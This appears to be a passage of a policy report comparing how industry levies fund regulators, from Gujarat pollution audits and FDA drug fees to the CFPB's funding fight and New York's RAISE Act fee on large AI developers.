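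The argument can hold even for a levy that suffers both substitution and a lapse. Suppose a yearly budget would give a monitoring network 50 a year for five years after a disaster, then 20 a year for the next fifteen as interest faded, for a total of 550. A levy that gave it 40 a year but lapsed completely for five of the twenty years would provide 600. That is slightly more money, but the levy might still be the worse choice if the network's trained staff all left during the lapse.

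Testing the argument would require comparing similar programmes with and without a levy over a period long enough to include quiet years. A researcher would need to know how fast each programme's funding was growing before the levy began, and how its total budget, not just the levy revenue, changed afterwards. Measures of the work itself would also help, such as the number of instruments running or sites waiting for money. Comparing a healthy levy with a budget-funded programme chosen because it was neglected would prove very little.

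The lapse of Superfund's taxes comes fairly close to such a test. Congress kept the programme going after the taxes ran out, but its budget was below $1.2 billion in five of the years between 2008 and 2021, inflation reduced what that money could buy, and the queue of unfunded sites grew. When the taxes came back, total funding rose even though Congress cut appropriations. This supports the defenders, but not conclusively. The Congress that revived the taxes also gave the programme $3.5 billion of general revenue, so it might have spent more on clean-ups even without the taxes.

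## Are supervisors paid by industry captured by it?

A levy can raise plenty of money and still fail if the companies that pay it gain influence over their supervisors. The best evidence of this danger comes from companies that hire their own auditors. In the Indian state of Gujarat, auditors working for the factories they audited falsely reported about 29 percent of pollution readings as within the legal limit. A redesigned system cut these false reports by about 80 percent. The evidence about public regulators that charge fees, such as the US drug regulator, is weaker and disputed.

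### Who picks the checker and who spends the money

Listed companies choose and pay the accountants who audit them. The accountants want to be rehired the next year but may lose the client if they write a strict report, and a firm can win business by being known as lenient. AI developers would also pay their own verifiers under the FRONTIER Act.

A company that pays fees to a public regulator usually can't switch to another one if it is unhappy. The industry has more power as a group, because it can bargain over the size of the fees and what the regulator must do in return. *Models for financing the regulation of pharmaceutical promotion* says that Britain's medicines regulator drew all its income from licensing fees. It warns that a regulator dependent on industry money might alter its decisions to keep that money, and that its income could rise and fall with the number of applications.

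Companies can also pay into a pool that a third party spends. A company then has no direct way to reward a lenient checker or punish a strict one. To get lenient treatment, it would have to influence whoever runs the pool. That is easier if the payers have seats on the pool's board, or if payments are voluntary and a large donor can threaten to stop paying, much as a client can threaten to change checkers.

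### The experiment in Gujarat

In 1996 Gujarat's high court ordered factories that were likely to pollute heavily to submit yearly audits by outside firms. The plants chose and paid the auditors, and hardly anybody checked the work. Auditors did have to renew their certification every two years, could audit a plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so an auditor who took all the required measurements would have lost money.

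*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment that tested a different system with the state's pollution regulator in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly assigned about half of all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions to new rules. Each of these plants had to use an auditor the researchers picked by lottery. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

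The remaining plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the experiment, the researchers sent engineers to repeat readings at a sample of these plants too. For soot and dust from boilers, the auditors had reported 7 percent of readings above the limit, but the engineers found 59 percent above it. The auditors had put 73 percent of their readings just below the limit (75 to 100 percent of it), while only 19 percent of the engineers' readings fell in that range. The auditors were evidently making up numbers that would pass without attracting attention.

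Across all pollutants, false passes fell from about 29 percent of readings under the old system to about 5 percent under the new one. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution at the plants under the new rules. The improvement therefore probably did not come from more honest auditors joining the scheme.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower than the comparison group's. J-PAL, the research network that ran the study, gives the reduction as 28 percent in its summary, *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Part of the difference came from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the effect shrank to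 between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

Nearly all the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely rose. This fits the way the regulator punished violations, which gave plants just above the limit little reason to fear an honest audit. The regulator threatened to close plants or cut off their power in more than 70 percent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in less than 10 percent of cases where it was under one and a half times the limit.

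The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from paying auditors out of a pool. The researchers introduced all four changes together, and testing every combination would have required 16 groups of about 30 plants each, too few to measure anything reliably. The changes also depend on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, they could look for a lenient one no matter who paid the fee. If the fee were too low, even an auditor picked by lottery would skip measurements. And without repeat measurements, a plant could pay an auditor on the side with little risk.

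There is some separate evidence for the package's accuracy bonus and rechecks. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus began, which is consistent with auditors becoming more truthful. Auditors whose work had recently been rechecked also became more accurate at plants still under the old rules. Neither comparison was randomised, and there is no similar evidence for the pool. The pool's money also came from research funds rather than the plants, so the experiment did not test an industry levy.

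A study of credit ratings cited by Duflo and colleagues comes closer to isolating the effect of payment. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the rated companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency appeared to have more business at stake. But the companies also chose the agency they paid, so the study doesn't separate the effect of payment from the effect of choice.

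Gujarat adopted random assignment and fixed fees across the state in 2015. Software now picks the auditor, and the plants pay. The regulator had also approved repeat measurements by outside experts, but 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) reports that its officials were still only reading through the audit reports. The state had therefore left out one of the parts supported by some separate evidence, so the statewide system may not cut false passes by 80 percent. Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, consulted on similar schemes but changed nothing.

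The researchers tentatively estimated that the full package cost about $1,300 a plant and brought benefits worth $7,300. The estimate of benefits depends on rough assumptions about the harm pollution does, but the package could be worthwhile even if the benefits were much smaller.

### Drug-review fees

A company that dislikes the decisions of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can't drop it as a regulator, so any influence that fees bring has to work differently. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) of 1992, drug companies pay much of the cost of reviewing their products, and the FDA commits to target times for decisions. The fee for an application that included clinical data was $4.3 million in fiscal 2025 (Eglovitch, 2025, *Makary suggests lower PDUFA fees as reauthorization process begins*).

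The law limits the most obvious danger, that the FDA might approve more drugs to earn more money. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs*, the legislation generally sets the total fee revenue for the first year and adjusts it annually. Approving one more drug therefore makes little difference to the agency's income. The law also includes conditions meant to ensure that fees supplement congressional funding rather than replace it.

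But the programme expires every five years, and the FDA negotiates the next version with the industry in private. The two sides agree on a letter that sets out what the FDA will do with the money, and the agency sends the letter to Congress. Unless Congress then passes a new law, the FDA loses its authority to collect the fees. The agency can hardly walk away from the talks, because it depends so heavily on this money. *Characterizing public participation in Prescription Drug User Fee Act reauthorization, 2010–2021* (Ziaks, Koda and colleagues, 2026) puts fees at more than 70 percent of the FDA's budget for human drugs in fiscal 2025. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* gives 27 percent for 1993, though for a slightly different budget.

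The FDA's average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. That 14-month reduction is a large gain for a patient waiting for an effective drug. Fees paid for more reviewers, and the FDA promised to decide on 90 percent of standard applications within 10 months. The effect of the extra staff is hard to separate from that of the deadlines.

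Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) asked whether the deadlines also made decisions worse. They found that 14 percent of drugs approved shortly before a deadline later had serious safety problems, meaning they left the market or received the FDA's most severe warning, compared with 3 percent of other drugs.

The FDA replied that it could not reproduce these numbers. Douglas Throckmorton, a senior FDA official, also pointed out that the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before their deadlines, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. Carpenter admitted missing four or five severe warnings, but said the FDA's own records had missed many too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures as 15 percent of 88 drugs approved near the deadline and 5 percent of 226 others. These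 are roughly 13 and 11 drugs, so a few disputed cases could change the result considerably.

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, found the same link over a longer period. They suggested that hurried reviewers may have too little time for the final stages, when they settle a drug's warnings and plan how to manage its risks. They acknowledged that faster decisions might still do more good than harm. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, responded that the new data contained clear errors and the analysis left out obvious alternative explanations. After correcting for both, they found no statistically significant link. Nardinelli was an FDA economist, so the agency's side had a stake in the answer, but that doesn't make the criticism wrong. A drug with worrying trial results might well keep reviewers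 busy until the last moment and also turn out to be less safe.

Even if the link is real, the deadlines caused the harm. Congress could impose deadlines on an agency funded entirely by taxes, or let an agency charge fees without setting deadlines. Capture is a concern because the companies paying the fees help set the deadlines and other conditions. *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA* cites research arguing that repeated negotiations have increased the industry's influence, with more drugs getting accelerated approval on weaker evidence. This is plausible, but patient groups had also campaigned for faster approvals, so the industry may not have been the main cause.

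Access to the negotiations is uneven. The latest talks took 127 sessions with industry (Orelli, 2026, *BIO 2026*). The FDA held a separate series of consultations with patient and consumer groups. The seventh, in May 2026, was a half-hour online meeting at which staff confirmed that the negotiations with industry were over (FDA, 2026). The outside groups are not always independent of industry either. Ziaks and colleagues found that 45 of the 54 participants they examined from the previous round of consultations had ties to the drug industry.

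FDA's *Public Meeting on the Reauthorization of the Prescription Drug User Fee Act*, a 2025 slide deck, says the fee talks with industry involve "No discussion of policy." Yet the 2026 talks covered where companies should run their first human trials. The FDA had proposed a $10 million penalty for running them abroad. By April, industry negotiators appeared to have turned this into a $2 million discount for running them in the United States, according to BioCentury's *Industry shifts FDA from punitive to reward-based America First PDUFA policy* (2026). The administration had brought its own policy into the talks, and the companies then used the talks to get better terms.

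The FDA took public comments on the proposed agreement until 16 October and must send its recommendations to Congress by 15 January 2027, according to Akin Gump's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward*. The current law expires in September 2027. Congress could still insist on different priorities. *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency* argues for using fee legislation this way, and notes that the previous agreement also covered work on the system that detects safety problems after approval. But legislators who push for major changes risk delaying a law the agency needs to pay its staff.

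### Compulsory money after Enron

The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts with misleading accounts. At the time, the American bodies that wrote accounting rules and oversaw auditors depended heavily on money from the professions and companies their work affected.

The Public Oversight Board, which supervised the auditing profession's self-regulation, is an example of the risk of relying on industry funding. In 2000 the federal securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), wanted the board to examine whether large audit firms were complying with independence rules. The professional body that funded the board said it would not pay for the reviews. The board voted to dissolve itself in early 2002.

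In 2001 the international accounting standards body asked Enron to donate $500,000 over five years. According to an email from Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, an Enron executive wanted to know whether the money would bring "formal or informal access" to the standard-setting process. There is no sign that Enron gained influence this way, but the email shows why people worried about voluntary funding.

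Congress responded with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect auditors and punish misconduct. The act also required companies to pay one fee for the new board and another for the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes American accounting rules. Each body sets a budget, which the SEC reviews. Most of the cost falls on listed companies in proportion to their market value, so a company owes the same amount whether or not it likes the body's decisions. For example, if a body needs $400 million from listed companies, a company that makes up 0.1 percent of their total value pays $400,000.

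The fee removed the threat that had stopped the earlier reviews, but it did not protect the standards board from politicians. During the financial crisis, banks complained that accounting rules forced them to report excessive losses on assets that were hard to sell. At a hearing in March 2009, members of Congress threatened to change the rules themselves if the board did not act, and the board relaxed them within three weeks.

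The reform also did not remove the basic conflict of interest in auditing, because companies still choose and pay their auditors. Duflo and colleagues point out that Congress did not make companies change audit firms regularly, even though three former heads of the SEC supported the idea. The overseer now has compulsory funding, but the auditors it oversees still depend on their clients.

### Britain's gambling levy

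Britain made a similar change in 2025 to how it funds research into gambling harm and help for people affected by it. The regulator had required gambling companies to contribute each year but let them decide how much to give. Most of the money went through a charity, later called GambleAware. According to SBC News (2025), a 2005 law had given ministers the power to impose a levy, but they had never used it.

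The voluntary funding caused distrust even without proof that companies had influenced anything. The National Health Service (NHS) cut ties with GambleAware in 2022 over alleged conflicts of interest, according to Vixio's *GambleAware's Demise Stokes Fears Over Future Of UK Research, Treatment*. The charity's chief executive said the industry had no input into its research at any stage. GambleAware had long called for a compulsory levy, partly in the hope of ending arguments about its independence.

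The new levy took effect on 6 April 2025. Online operators pay 1.1 percent of their gross gambling yield, which is roughly what customers stake minus what they win back. Land-based casinos and betting shops pay 0.5 percent, and some smaller businesses pay 0.2 or 0.1 percent. The levy raised just under £120 million in its first year, according to the UK government's *Statutory gambling levy*. CMS's *UK Government's 2025 Statutory Levy on Gambling Operators* had cited an expectation of £90 million to £100 million a year by 2027.

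Half of the money goes to treatment, through the NHS in England and the Scottish and Welsh governments. Prevention gets 30 percent and research 20 percent, most of the latter through the national research funder. The payers do not choose the projects or the organisations that carry them out. But ministers direct the system, and a government that wanted to protect gambling jobs or tax revenue could favour research that was unlikely to threaten them.

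The change was hard on some existing services. In a December 2025 statement, a minister said that prevention grants in England would be available from April 2026, when GambleAware's funding ended (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The government had still not confirmed how it would fund treatment charities. On 31 March, SBC News (2026) reported the closure of TalkBanStop, which had combined software that blocks gambling sites with free support. Rules meant to keep out commercial influence had also excluded this useful service. The software company, Gamban, said the new prevention funder would not support it because it was a limited company.

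It is too early to tell whether the levy has made research more independent. One could compare the questions and findings of studies from before and after the change, but most of the new projects have barely started. The levy pays for research and care, not for the regulator that supervises gambling companies, so it provides little evidence of how an industry-funded supervisor would behave.

### Are tax-funded regulators any more independent?

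Defenders of industry funding reply that tax-funded regulators get captured too, and the best-known theory of capture supports them. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries often obtain regulation that serves their own interests. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which was funded by Congress and had not allowed a new major airline to start since 1938.

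The reason is much the same as in Berry's library example, where a few regular users outvote the many households that share the bill. If a lax rule saves ten companies £5 million each and costs 50 million people £2 each, every company can afford a lobbyist, but hardly anyone will write a letter over £2. This is true whoever pays the regulator's salaries.

A regulator can also depend on industry for expertise. The US Federal Aviation Administration gets its money mainly from aviation taxes and general revenue, not from fees on aircraft makers, but it still let Boeing's employees do much of the work to certify the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A congressional investigation concluded that the agency had delegated too much to the company. AI testing bodies could face similar pressure however they are funded, because developers have the models, most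 of the computing power and much of the specialist knowledge.

The prospect of industry jobs can also influence a supervisor's staff. One study found that 15 of 55 FDA reviewers of cancer and blood drugs later worked or consulted for the industry. This doesn't prove that they had been lenient, since companies might prefer to hire the most rigorous reviewers. But the audit overseer had a clear case of wrongdoing. Some of its staff moved to KPMG, one of the largest audit firms, and helped it get confidential lists of the audits that the overseer was about to inspect. KPMG paid $50 million to settle the matter in 2019. The overseer's compulsory fee gave it a secure income but didn't stop its employees from wanting better-paid jobs.

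These cases show that tax funding is not enough to keep a regulator independent, but industry funding could still do harm. A regulator that already depends on companies for information and future jobs may find it even harder to resist them if they also negotiate its budget. Comparing similar regulators with different funding would help, but it is hard to isolate the effect of funding. The FDA's fees, for example, arrived together with new deadlines and more staff.

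Industry funding probably matters less, on the present evidence, than whether the payers can choose their supervisor, withhold its money or bargain over its duties. In Gujarat, clients could choose their auditors. The Public Oversight Board's funders could withhold its money, and drug companies can bargain with the FDA. A compulsory levy stops payers from withholding money, but someone still has to prevent them from bargaining over how the supervisor works.

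### Which safeguards work?

Repeating a random sample of the checks has the best support. It was part of the package that worked in Gujarat, and separate evidence comes from accounting. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) compared foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States, some in countries that admitted the American overseer's inspectors and others in countries that didn't. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its financial controls. Countries that admit inspectors may differ in other ways, so this evidence is less convincing than a randomized experiment, but it supports the same conclusion.

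The only experimental evidence for assigning auditors and fixing an adequate fee comes from Gujarat, where both were tested as parts of a package. The package probably would not have worked if plants could still have hired the most lenient auditor. Assigning evaluators by annual lottery may suit AI less well, because an evaluator can need months to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for complicated work such as financial auditing.

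The case for compulsory contributions rests mostly on reasoning and a few examples. Funders sometimes use their power to withhold money, as they did with the Public Oversight Board, but no study discussed here measures how much a compulsory fee improves a supervisor's decisions. Keeping payers off the body that spends the money is also sensible but largely untested.

Waiting periods before staff can join the industry are also plausible, but they would make recruitment harder. Many AI specialists would turn down a public job that barred them from working for a developer for two years afterwards, and testing bodies already struggle to match private salaries. Public consultation has a poor record of offsetting industry influence, at least in the form the FDA uses. Paying for independent experts to take part in the negotiations might work better, though there is little evidence either way.

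Honest reports are also of little use unless someone has the power to act on them. In Gujarat, the plants that reduced their pollution were the ones the regulator was likely to shut down. The rest carried on much as before, even though the regulator had more accurate figures for them too.

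## Can a later government or court take the funding away?

A later government or court can take the funding away, although this is usually slower than cutting a yearly budget. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) does not need a yearly vote from Congress for its funding, but a 2025 law cut its maximum income by almost half. Its acting director then refused to request any money. Three federal judges have ruled against the refusal, and the Bureau is still open, though much weakened.

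### A director who would not ask for money

Congress created the Bureau after the 2008 financial crisis to police consumer lending. Each quarter, its director asks the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, for what is "reasonably necessary" instead of charging lenders a levy. The original ceiling was 12 percent of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for rising costs. That ceiling came to $823 million in fiscal 2025. The Bureau can also keep what it doesn't spend.

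Congress also originally allowed the president to remove the director only for inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance. The Supreme Court struck down that restriction in 2020. The Bureau kept its separate income, but the president could now dismiss at will the director who had to request it.

Payday lenders challenged the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's funding. The US Constitution allows money to leave the Treasury only under an appropriation, and the lenders argued that a permanent source of money, in an amount the agency chooses, didn't count as one. The Supreme Court rejected this argument by seven votes to two in *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Community Financial Services Association of America* (2024). Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that an appropriation is simply a law authorizing spending from a specified source for designated purposes. The first Congress had already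 allowed the customs service and the Post Office to be funded from their own fees, with no time limit.

The ruling allowed Congress to fund a body this way but did not oblige it to continue. In July 2025, Congress lowered the ceiling from 12 to 6.5 percent, or about $446 million for that year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *P.L. 119-21, the FY2025 Reconciliation Law, Provisions Related to CFPB Funding* (2025). The House had voted for $249 million, and the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee had first proposed zero. Republicans put the cut in a reconciliation bill, a type of budget bill that the Senate can pass by a simple majority. An amendment to keep the old ceiling failed after it drew a budget objection that required three-fifths of senators to waive.

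In *What's Next For CFPB After 'Big Beautiful' Funding Cuts*, Mogilnicki and Bartholomew (2025) expected the lower funding ceiling to have little separate effect in the short run because the administration already planned to shrink the Bureau. Its acting director, Russell Vought, had said he would request no more money for 2025.

In November 2025, the Justice Department gave the Bureau a legal reason not to request money from the Federal Reserve. The law lets the Bureau draw on the Federal Reserve's "combined earnings", and the department's lawyers read "earnings" as profits. The Federal Reserve had been making losses since 2022, largely because it was paying banks more interest than it earned on its bonds, so on this reading the Bureau had nothing to draw on. The Bureau told a court that it expected to run out of money by early 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *CFPB Cites DOJ in Claiming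 It Can't Fund Itself From Fed Pool* (2025).

The lawyers' argument had some support. In 2024 the Supreme Court had treated the Bureau's income as public money because the Federal Reserve's surplus would otherwise go to the Treasury, and a central bank making losses has no surplus to send. *Why Judge Jackson Is Wrong* (2026), published by the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor, adds that Congress had dropped an earlier draft that would have drawn on the system's "total system expenses" instead. But if the lawyers were right, a rise in interest rates could close the Bureau. Judge Edward Davila found that Congress had meant to create "a steady stream of funding" (ABA Banking Journal, 2026).

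Davila's ruling, in California in March 2026, was the second against the refusal. The first came on 30 December, when Judge Amy Berman Jackson in Washington ordered the requests to continue. Davila held that the director had to request money and could not decide independently whether the Federal Reserve had earned enough, according to Orrick's *District court rules CFPB must continue requesting funding from the Fed* (2026). A judge in Oregon ruled the same way in September 2026 and also found a breach of the separation of powers, according to the Maryland Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Brown Announces Win in CFPB Funding Lawsuit*. The Bureau appealed Davila's decision in May, so a higher court could still accept the profits argument.

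Vought obeyed the first order within two weeks, though he said he disagreed with it. He asked for $145 million for January to March 2026, a little over half of what the Bureau used to need each quarter. By then, bank examinations had stopped, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Requests $145 Million in Funding After Court Order*. The courts can make a director ask for money, but the law leaves the amount largely to the director's judgement. A director who thinks the Bureau should do very little can therefore request a small amount, and a court would find that harder to overrule than a refusal to request any.

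Lawsuits have also kept most of the remaining staff in their jobs. In June 2026 an appeals court blocked an attempt to fire nearly two-thirds of them, according to Kate Berry's *Appeals court sides with CFPB's union, blocks job cuts* (2026). The administration then paused its plans to let its nominee for director, Capital One executive Brian Johnson, decide whether to pursue them. A Senate committee approved Johnson 13 to 11 in September, according to Reuters' *US Senate panel votes to advance Trump pick for consumer watchdog* (2026).

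### Can an agency choose the size of a levy?

American telecoms companies pay into the Universal Service Fund, which subsidises phone and internet service for rural areas, poor households, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. The FCC, the communications regulator, sets the rate every quarter:

rate = the fund's expected costs ÷ the companies' expected revenue

For the first quarter of 2022 the rate was 25.2 percent, so a company expecting $100 million of revenue owed $25.2 million. Most companies pass the cost on to their customers. A private nonprofit, owned by an association of the companies, prepares the estimates and runs the fund from day to day. The rate takes effect if the FCC does nothing for 14 days after publishing it.

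A campaign group called Consumers' Research argued that Congress had given its power to tax to the FCC and, through the FCC, to a private company. An appeals court agreed. In June 2025, the Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to three in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*.

Congress may let an agency fill in the details of a law if the law supplies an "intelligible principle", meaning a general policy and limits that a court can check. The challengers wanted a stricter test for levies, with a fixed rate or a maximum sum in the statute. Justice Elena Kagan replied that a law letting the FCC collect up to $5 trillion would pass their test even though it would set no real limit. The actual law requires the FCC to collect a "sufficient" amount, which the Court read as barring it from raising much more or much less than its programmes cost.

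That ceiling works only because Congress also described what the money is for. The FCC may subsidise only essential, affordable services that most households already use, and only for the groups Congress named. According to SCOTUSblog, Justice Neil Gorsuch, dissenting, thought the agency still had something close to a "blank check" because the amount collected had varied so much over the years.

The decision matters for any levy that sets its total by the cost of the work and then divides that total among those who pay. Kagan noted that three of the main US banking regulators collect money from banks in this way, with no figure in the statute. If the challengers had won, the funding of all three would have been in doubt.

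The Court also accepted the private company's role because the company only advises the FCC, which appoints its directors, approves its budget and can change its estimates. A private body that set the rate itself would be much harder to defend. Judges also expect more guidance from Congress when an agency's power is wider, and scholars writing on the legal blog Notice & Comment think lower courts may develop this point. A statute that let an agency charge developers whatever "AI safety" required would be much easier to challenge than one that listed the tests and databases the money could pay for.

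Congress can still change or end the fund even though it survived in court, as the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) points out. But many of the companies that pay the levy joined the FCC in defending it, because some receive subsidies from the fund and all gain from a network that reaches more people.

### An attempt to abolish the audit overseer

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) got its compulsory fee after Enron so that the accounting profession could not cut off its money. In 2025 the threat came from Congress instead, when the House passed a bill to move the board's work into its parent agency, the SEC. The Senate Banking Committee's first draft had a similar section.

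Both chambers put the plan in the same reconciliation bill as the cut to the CFPB. The Senate's Byrd rule lets members strike parts of such a bill that have no effect on the budget, or only an incidental one. The Senate's adviser on procedure reportedly found that four of the committee's eight sections broke the rule, according to the Congressional Research Service's *P.L. 119-21, the FY2025 Reconciliation Law, Title III* (2025). The section on the audit board was one of them, and the chairman dropped it. Abolishing the board through an ordinary bill would have required 60 votes to overcome a filibuster.

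The proposal to lower the CFPB's funding ceiling to zero failed the same test, but the cut to 6.5 percent passed. The final law also abolished a reserve fund that the SEC had used for technology projects without a yearly vote, and sent the balance to the Treasury. Under this procedure, it seems easier for a bare majority to take away a body's money than its legal duties, so a body can keep all of its duties but have too little money to carry them out.

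The SEC changed the board's direction without Congress, because it appoints the members and approves the budget. In July 2025 the board's chair, Erica Williams, left at the request of the SEC's new chairman, Paul Atkins. The SEC then approved a 2026 budget of about $362 million, roughly 9 percent below the year before, which reduced the fee companies paid. A 9 percent cut may be reasonable, and some of it came from lower pay for board members. But the SEC could make a much deeper cut the same way, without a vote in Congress.

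### The wrong kind of legal act

The European Commission charges very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, for the cost of supervising them under the Digital Services Act. It estimates its costs for the year and divides them among the services by number of users. No company pays more than 0.05 percent of its worldwide profit from the previous year.

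If supervision costs €50 million and one platform has a fifth of all users, its share is €10 million. But if its owner made a profit of €6 billion, its fee is capped at €3 million, and the other companies cover the remaining €7 million. A company that makes a loss pays nothing, however many users it has. Meta complained that this left profitable companies paying for the rest.

Meta and TikTok sued the Commission over their first bills. In September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the decisions that set the fees because the Commission had put its method for counting users in those individual decisions. The Court held that the method belonged in a delegated act, a general rule that the European Parliament or the member states can veto, because it largely determines what each company pays. This ground was narrower than the companies' complaints about fairness.

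The Court found nothing wrong with the duty to pay. It kept the annulled decisions in force for up to 12 months while the Commission replaced the method with one adopted as a delegated act, so the Commission did not have to refund the money at once. If the annulment had taken effect immediately, the supervisors could have lost part of their income over a drafting error. Any levy with a few large payers is likely to face this sort of lawsuit, since each company has enough at stake to pay for lawyers.

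### What slowed the attacks

A separate income removed the need for a yearly vote, but the CFPB's director still had to request the money, and the SEC still had to approve the audit board's budget. A levy that payers owe directly to the body, at a rate that stays in force until changed, would be harder to stop by doing nothing. Rules protecting leaders from removal have not been a reliable substitute. The Supreme Court weakened the audit board's protections in 2010 and struck down the CFPB director's in 2020.

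Clear duties in the statute protected the funding better. The judges could order the CFPB's director to request money because they read the law as requiring the request. If Congress had written only that the director "may" ask, refusing would probably have been lawful.

A legal duty also protects an agency only if someone can sue to enforce it. The CFPB had a staff union, nonprofits that relied on its services, and state attorneys general who used its help in their own cases. An AI testing body might have few such allies. Its benefits to the public are too diffuse for most people to bring a case, and developers may welcome its closure. Giving regular users, such as state regulators, a legal right to its reports would create more potential plaintiffs.

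It is harder to give the companies that pay a levy a reason to defend it. Telecoms companies defend the Universal Service Fund because they get something back from it, while Meta and TikTok get only supervision for their fees. AI developers might defend a testing body if its approval helped them sell their models, but they would then also have a reason to want easy approval.

### Should a legislature be able to end it?

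The payday lenders had a serious argument that permanent funding weakens democratic control. Under yearly budgets, either chamber of Congress can end an agency's funding by refusing to renew it. Permanent funding continues until both chambers pass a law to stop it, and the president can veto that law. One Congress can therefore make its preferences hard for later voters to undo. The framers of the Constitution worried enough about this to limit army funding to two years at a time, and even Justice Thomas acknowledged in the majority opinion that the CFPB's funding "diminished" its accountability.

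This is a good reason not to make a levy too hard to repeal. The testing body may turn out to be useless or captured, or voters may want to spend the money on something else. But it doesn't justify what happened at the CFPB in late 2025, when Vought refused to ask for money even though nobody in Congress had voted to close the Bureau. Congress, by contrast, lowered the funding ceiling in a public vote, and the president signed the law. In July 2026 Vought took his case to Congress, which could settle it. He told a House panel that the agency shouldn't "exist in its current form" and urged members to rein in its funding, according to Law360's *'Bind Our Agency'*.

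An expiry date would give each new legislature a say, but it would also let one chamber end the levy by doing nothing, much as Congress let the Superfund taxes lapse in 1995. A better compromise is to require a review every few years, with a vote on whether to keep the levy, but let it continue unless the legislature repeals it.

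## Which levies on AI developers exist or have been proposed?

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, lets the state charge the largest AI developers for the cost of supervising them. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would charge developers only for maintaining a register and leave them to hire their own auditors. Several other proposed taxes on AI companies would fund something other than safety, such as the arts or support for people who lose their jobs.

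### New York's levy

Section 1428 of New York's General Business Law, *Large frontier developer disclosure*, requires the state's Department of Financial Services to charge large frontier developers "pro rata shares" of the direct and indirect costs of administering the act. As with the Dutch water boards, the bills are calculated from the cost. A developer that hasn't paid, or hasn't filed a statement of who owns it and how to reach it, may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state.

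The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the bill that contains the act's final wording, defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers must still report serious incidents but do not pay the levy.

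Andrew Gounardes and Alex Bores, the state legislators who sponsored the act, presented the fee as one of the act's strengths. Their announcement, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (New York State Senate, 2025), lists an office "funded by fees on developers themselves" among the ways the act goes beyond California's AI safety law.

The new office is called DIGIT (Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust). It registers large developers, receives their quarterly summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and reviews reports of serious incidents, which developers must send within 72 hours. From 2028 it must also publish an annual report. Its first full-time employee is Marc Gilman, a former head of compliance at an AI security company, according to *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026). Registration opened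 on 10 November. Section 1428 does not take effect until January, so the state must have used other money to set up the office.

New York has created a levy without a special-purpose board. DIGIT is an office within the Department of Financial Services and reports to its superintendent, whom the governor appoints. Under the statute, developers "shall be assessed", so a superintendent who refused to send bills would probably lose in court, as the acting director of the CFPB did. But a superintendent could keep the office very small, which would reduce the bills.

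### What the statute leaves open

The act doesn't specify how to measure a developer's "pro rata" share, which could arguably be either an equal share or one based on revenue. If DIGIT cost $12 million a year and six companies had to pay, equal shares would be $2 million each. If the department divided the cost in proportion to total revenue, a conglomerate with $300 billion of the group's combined $400 billion would owe $9 million, and a specialist developer with $2 billion would owe $60,000.

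The act also sets no ceiling on the total, apart from requiring that the money cover the costs of this act, and it provides no reserve. If one of the six companies merged with another or left the state, the rest would have to cover its share, and the office would have no savings to pay for an expensive investigation that came up halfway through the year.

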